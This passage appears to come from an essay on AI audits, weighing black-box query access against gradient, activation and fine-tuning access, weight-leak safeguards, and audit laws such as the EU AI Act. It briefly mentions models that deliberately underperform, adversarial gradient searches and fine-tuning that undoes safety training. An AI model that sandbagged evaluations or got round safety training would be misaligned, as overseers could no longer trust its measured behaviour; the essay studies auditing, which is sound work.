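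None of these tools used gradients, so the benchmark doesn't show how useful gradients are to an auditor. Most of the activation tools also worked from 50 fixed prompts, which may have missed the situations in which a behaviour appears. Sheshadri and colleagues cite other studies in which access to internals mattered more. In one, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In another, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions.

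*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests that access to internals might help most when a model's outputs never mention its bias. In its tests on models with planted biases, black-box auditing succeeded more often the more a model's outputs mentioned the bias (the correlation was 0.79). The paper also argues that researchers should test white-box tools together with ordinary outputs, since anyone who can read activations can also ask the model questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that help with planted behaviours may help less with behaviours that arise naturally.

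### The argument that black-box audits are insufficient

An audit is a structured evaluation of a system's risks, often by an outside body. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system cannot audit it rigorously. Google had taken nearly the opposite position in 2021, when it told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

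They argue that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a small fraction, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the results depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the tested cases without fixing the underlying fault. These limits are hard to dispute, but they apply to testing in general. An auditor with gradients cannot test every input either and still has to choose where to look.

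Much therefore depends on whether white-box searches find more failures. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as roundabout versions of white-box ones, since they estimate a gradient that an auditor with white-box access could compute directly. This is largely right for images, but the evidence is weaker for text, as the comparisons in the previous section showed. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive and that people write some of the best attacks, but they reply that the methods find different failures. Gradient searches tend to produce unintelligible strings that a person would never think of, so an auditor who has only people and black-box searches would probably miss all of these.

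They also want auditors to attack the hidden activations directly. This avoids the constraint that text can only change in whole tokens, and a model that withstands changes to its activations is likely to withstand changes to its input. But a successful attack is harder to interpret because the altered activations, like a soft prompt, may not correspond to any text a user could type.

Another premise is that queries can only prove that a failure exists, while access to a model's internals can provide evidence that one does not. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can look for a pattern in the answers, but one with access to activations can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and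 so can't be adapting its answers to them. The reasoning is sound, but one classifier may miss information that another would find. A successful classifier is weaker evidence that the model adapts its answers, since it may represent a user's politics without using them. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect.

Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also find abilities that its developer has hidden but not removed, because training on a few harmful examples can undo much of the model's safety training. This test matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone might steal it. Auditors do not need the weights to run it, because a company can offer fine-tuning through a remote interface, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5.

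They also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results rather than the model's internals. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can look elsewhere, and one who knows that a separate filter checks the model's output can test the filter and the model separately. The question writers' experience with old quiz questions also suggests that this kind of information helps.

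Together, these premises support the conclusion that more access allows a more thorough audit. They give less reason to think that each added level of access is worth granting. AuditBench's results show that an auditor can have the information and still miss the fault.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what access an audit requires. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce many models that behave differently, so none of these is enough to determine how a particular system behaves. For that, auditors need access to the finished model, and the least intrusive way to examine it is to send it queries.

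Cen and Alur see four advantages in auditing a system through queries alone. First, the company reveals no code, data or weights. Second, the auditor can test the system before release and on situations that have not yet come up. Third, the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design, so a regulator can standardise it. Fourth, software is easy to query repeatedly. A hiring manager who knows about an audit can give false answers, whereas Cen and Alur say that a model's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in use. That guarantee holds only if the auditor is querying the same system that the public uses, and they list proving that the two are the same as an open problem.

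The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur also say that black-box access is not always sufficient, since it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions and little about how to correct a fault, and they mention log-probabilities as a useful addition. Their main contribution is a way to decide how much access a given audit needs. They write the requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, which complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. A limit on the worst case, for example, is

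$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta$$

where ℓ measures the harm of the system's output for input *x*, *S* is the set of inputs that the rule covers, and η is the most harm that the rule allows. A rule about fairness might instead limit the difference between the average selection rates of two groups.

An auditor can estimate an average from a sample, without access to the model's internals. If a hiring tool selects about 30% of applicants from each of two groups, 1,000 queries per group are enough to measure the difference to within about four percentage points.

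Adversarial inputs concern a model's worst case, which random sampling can easily miss. With Redwood's original classifier as a filter, 1,000 random outputs would have had only a 3% chance of containing an injury. Contractors without the tool found a failure in 20 minutes by searching for one. Scores and gradients help with this kind of search, so the argument for deeper access is strongest when a rule concerns the worst case.

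Cen and Alur also point out that the burden of proof affects how much access companies choose to give. If the law presumes that a system complies until an auditor shows otherwise, the company gains by revealing as little as possible, but if the company has to prove compliance, it has a reason to give auditors more access.

### Leaks and supervised access

The main objection to white-box audits is that weights can leak. A competitor could then copy the model, and anyone with the weights could run gradient searches on it or remove its safety training. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard.

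The first is technical. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets auditors run white-box methods through a research interface, which could return gradients or activations without the weights. In another version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model, and the company then runs them on the real one. Someone who can request the right combinations of weights and activations through such an interface may still be able to reconstruct the model, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They describe designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface as an open problem.

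Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. On-site work gives auditors more freedom than an interface does, but they have to travel and the company has to host them.

Legal duties would support both arrangements. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality clauses, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest, and public agencies in the United States enforce these rules. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make AI auditors no riskier than a company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because each auditor is one more person who could leak something, and a company can't take back weights that have become public.

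Searches can usually use a level of access between ordinary outputs and a copy of the weights. Redwood's list of replacements requires only scores, and its highlighting requires one gradient per passage. A company could provide both through a supervised interface with much less risk than handing over the model.

### What auditors are entitled to

According to Casper and colleagues, developers did most of the testing of their own unreleased models as of January 2024. As far as the public knew, the outside auditors that developers invited had black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues expect companies to keep access narrow unless the law requires more.

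Laws that require audits often specify little about access. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools require a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, based on records of past use. Cen and Alur note that the auditor may use other test data only when there are too few records, so the law does not guarantee even the right to send queries. California's privacy law requires risk assessments but lets companies leave trade secrets out of them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and gives some researchers special access to data, but it also protects confidential information.

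The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on sale and after any substantial change. The provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the system. For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the European Commission request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, to the reasoning those models write out before they answer, and to versions with the fewest safety measures.
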